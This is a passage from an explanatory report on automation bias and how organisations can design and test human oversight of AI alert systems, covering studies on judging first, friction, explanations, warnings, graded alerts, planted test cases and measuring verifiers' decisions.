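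*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether the duty of oversight is met. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that staff had received training, had heard about automation bias and had a stop button. This takes little effort, but staff could meet every item and still approve whatever the machine recommended. Researchers could instead watch verifiers at work and measure how often they catch and correct wrong outputs. That tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest using experiments when a checklist is inconclusive.

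A checklist would probably have missed the failure at Kenwood High School, where trained staff cancelled the alert correctly but the cancellation never reached the officers who acted on it.

The EU may adopt some form of testing for automation bias. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight, has one clause on awareness of automation bias, another headed "Testing for automation bias", and a third on keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft in August 2026 for comment until October. If the EU formally recognises the final version, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

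Testing answers Green's first point but not necessarily his second, because an organisation could fail a test and carry on. Green wants agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit the evidence for public review. On that view, a system whose verifiers fail the test should not go into use until someone fixes the check.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

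Having verifiers record their own judgment first makes them look at the evidence before they see the machine's answer. In two experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy most when they saw it before making their own judgment.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that, among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool, those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore protects against over-confirming, but it can make people dismiss more correct alerts. It could also reduce omission errors, because a radiologist who has not yet seen the AI's marks must search the whole image. These benefits are not guaranteed, since Pesapane's radiologists followed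 nearly as many altered ratings when they judged first as when they did not.

The method's main drawback is that it takes more time, because the verifier considers each case twice. It is also hard to use with people who see only flagged events. A gunshot detection company could mix in sounds that the software had classified as harmless and hide all the classifications until the reviewer had answered, but adding one such sound for every alert would double the reviewer's work.

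### Hiding or reordering the machine's output

Fingerprint examiners often work from a list made by a computer, which compares a print from a crime scene with a database and ranks the most similar ones. The examiner then decides whether any of them matches. Dror and colleagues (2012) added 3,680 such lists to the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the true match appeared. Examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down. The position of the true match also affected how often they wrongly rejected it or called it inconclusive.

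A laboratory could shuffle the list and hide the similarity scores to guard against examiners confirming the top candidates or dismissing the lower ones too readily. However, the ranking is evidence, and hiding it slows the search. If the match is usually ranked first, an examiner who stops on finding it usually examines only one print. With a shuffled list of 15, the same examiner would examine eight on average.

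Another option is to withhold the candidates until the examiner has studied the crime-scene print. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whom a computer search had listed as a candidate. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that after finding some real similarities, the examiners had begun to see features in the Madrid print that were actually in Mayfield's. The FBI now has examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before they compare it with a candidate. This takes some extra time, but it leaves a record of what the examiner saw before the candidate could influence them.

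### Forcing a pause or a reason

A pause or a required explanation makes it harder to accept or reject an alert without thinking. In a study with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of slowing people down. Some had to wait for the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to decide before seeing it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff may want to remove the designs that work best.

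*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes two other kinds of friction on philosophical grounds. It suggests using a "reflection machine", which prompts people to reconsider their decisions, and presenting "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the system's output. The paper distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the contradictory evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows about it and follows the system anyway. A pause seems more likely to help with the weak form. Someone who has already seen the evidence and still defers to the system may need a reason to doubt it, which a pause would not provide.

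Friction can also keep people from dismissing too many alerts if it makes alerts harder to reject. In a trial that Strom and colleagues published in 2010, some doctors who tried to prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously got an alert that was very hard to override. They dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% among doctors who got the usual warning. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

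The organisation must therefore decide which answer to make harder. Beck's participants flagged fewer wrong figures when they had to type a correction, because the extra work applied only to objecting. Requiring a reason for either answer would treat both errors alike, but verifiers may habitually give a stock reason, and the time adds up. A 15-second pause on each of the 50,900 alerts in the first section's example would take 212 hours.

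### Explanations and warnings

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies, with 19,774 participants in total, and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their accuracy. This is disappointing because many designers hope that an explanation will let the verifier see when the machine is wrong, which would guard against both kinds of error. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who knew little about AI.

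Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with breathing failure and asked for diagnoses. Advice from a deliberately biased AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The highlighted areas were sometimes irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a clue that the AI was unreliable.

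Romeo and Conti think designers should focus on getting people to verify the output. An explanation is easy to display, but people still have to check the output themselves.

A warning that AI makes mistakes is even easier to provide, and it is close to the awareness that Article 14 requires. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy by judging which of two colours was more common. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of which had the same mixture of colours. The participants then classified more samples without the AI.

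In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The "20% wrong" group made fewer errors on the misleading samples than the group told nothing, though the difference was clear only in the second half of the assisted phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising error is better than emphasising accuracy, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly in that half.

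The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, but they still followed more of its wrong advice. People can know how often a machine is wrong without knowing which of its outputs are wrong.

A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped in the second experiment. In the third, however, people with AI support and the warning still made more errors than people who worked unaided. This suggests that a warning is a weak substitute for a better check. It does not show that AI support is harmful in general, because the task was easy enough to do well alone.

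The experiments found no significant difference between an AI that raised false alarms and one that missed disease, so a warning may reduce both over-confirming and misplaced reassurance. It does not help a nurse who already thinks most alerts are false, and it could make that nurse dismiss more real ones.

### Alerts that show how likely they are

When a detector uses the same signal for a near-certain threat and a faint suspicion, the verifier has no reason to treat them differently. A graded alert instead has several levels, such as "possible" and "probable". Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded and ordinary alerts in a laboratory task that people did alongside other work. With graded alerts, people trusted the system more, responded to more alerts and did better at both. They did best when they could also check the underlying data. Checking hurt their other work when the alerts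 were ordinary, but not when they were graded.

Grades can guard against both errors, because they give people a reason to act on strong alerts and be sceptical of weak ones. They may still lead people to ignore the weakest alerts, some of which will be real threats. The grades must also match how often alerts are right, because a badly calibrated score, like the 90% at Kenwood, would encourage people to confirm too many alerts. Hospitals could also use grades to reduce alert volume, by interrupting clinicians only for the higher ones.

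### Designing the pair

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, went further and asked which cases people should judge at all. In their experiment at MIT, most recently described in an August 2026 version of the paper, people recruited online judged whether statements were true or false. They could see an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers measured V(x), the share of statements that people classified correctly when the AI's estimate was x. If the estimates are well calibrated, following the AI is better whenever

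V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

For example, if the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, accepting it automatically will be right 95% of the time. If people who see that estimate are right only 90% of the time, letting them decide makes the result less accurate.

People did worse than the AI when it was confident, because they gave its estimates too little weight, but they did better than it when it was unsure. The best design therefore let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases, along with its estimate. Hiding the estimate in those cases made almost no difference, which suggests that organisations could keep verifiers independent there with little loss in performance.

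When people had to decide every case, showing them the estimates was significantly better than hiding them. A "stoplight" with three levels (likely false, uncertain or likely true) worked about as well as exact probabilities. The researchers predicted the accuracy of five designs from their first measurements, then tested the designs on people. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, so an organisation might be able to compare designs without running a separate experiment on each.

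In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people gave the AI too little weight because they were overconfident in their own information. They judged the AI's reliability about correctly, so telling them how good it is would not correct the problem, though feedback on their own mistakes might.

Sending only uncertain cases to people mainly guards against over-dismissing, because nobody can overrule the AI when it is confidently right. It also means that nobody catches the AI's confident mistakes. The experiment scored both kinds of error equally, so an organisation would have to change the rule if a miss was much worse than a false alarm. The best division of work also changes as AI improves. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best design still sent some cases to people but was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

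### Planted threats

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments showed that this was largely because people needed stronger evidence before reporting a tool, which also reduced false alarms.

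Airports counter this with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report it see a message that it was a test, and those who don't see a message that they missed it. This makes threats seem more common and gives screeners feedback that real bags almost never provide. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

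Planted threats guard against screeners dismissing alerts too readily. However, the tests take time and can make screeners too quick to flag a threat, which produces more false alarms. Screeners may also learn to recognise the inserted pictures, in which case a high score would be weak evidence that they can spot real weapons.

An organisation that worries its staff confirm alerts too readily should also plant false ones. A school safety office's software could show staff pictures of umbrellas and clarinets labelled as guns, and reveal the test as soon as someone confirmed one, before anyone called the police. Staff should know that tests occur, so that they do not feel tricked, but not which alerts are tests.

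### How an organisation can measure its own verifiers

Planted cases can also show how much an alert changes a verifier's judgment. The organisation should choose at random which verifiers see each case with an alert and which see it without one. Any alert on a harmless planted case is known to be wrong.

The table gives invented results for two teams that perform equally well without alerts.

| Team and condition | Threats confirmed | Harmless events confirmed | d′ | c |
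|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams, no alert | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Team A, with alert | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | −0.30 |
| Team B, with alert | 60% | 4% | 2.00 | +0.75 |

Team A responds too little to alerts, unless they are much less reliable than those from the detector in the first section's example. That detector would justify lowering the threshold for confirming an event, expressed as a likelihood ratio, by a factor of 19, but team A lowered its threshold by a factor of only about 2.9. Its response still looks like priming, because an alert makes the team more than twice as likely to confirm a harmless event. Team B demands about 2.8 times as much evidence after an alert as without one. No detector better than chance could justify that, so team B has probably learned to dismiss alerts.

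The results will be imprecise if there are few tests. If a team wrongly confirms 20 of 100 planted false alerts, its true error rate is probably between 12% and 28%. With only 20 tests, the range would be more than twice as wide. Waiting for real threats would take much longer. Only one alert in 54 was real in that example, so it would take about 5,400 alerts to collect 100 real threats.

Tests cannot entirely replace the outcomes of real alerts, since verifiers may behave differently if they suspect a test. Because rejected alerts usually go uninvestigated, the organisation should investigate a random sample of them. In the first section's example, 1,000 alerts rejected by the dismissive verifier would include about ten real threats, compared with about two for the neutral verifier. Such a sample would be expensive if each investigation required a police visit, but a hospital could often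 check the patient's later records to see whether the threat was real.

The organisation also needs to record what the verifier saw, how long they looked, what they decided and whether anyone acted on that decision. Recording whether anyone acted would reveal a case like Kenwood. A long record might also show that a verifier is biased, which a single wrong decision cannot establish, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out.

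A checklist from the EDPS (2026) recommends keeping decision logs, searching for the underlying cause of each failure, and reviewing the whole system instead of blaming one person. It also recommends reassessing human oversight whenever the automated system changes. This applies even when an update improves the system. If a new version of a detector raised half as many false alerts but found as many threats, each alert would be about twice as strong as evidence. Verifiers who had correctly learned to be sceptical of the old version would be too sceptical of the new one.
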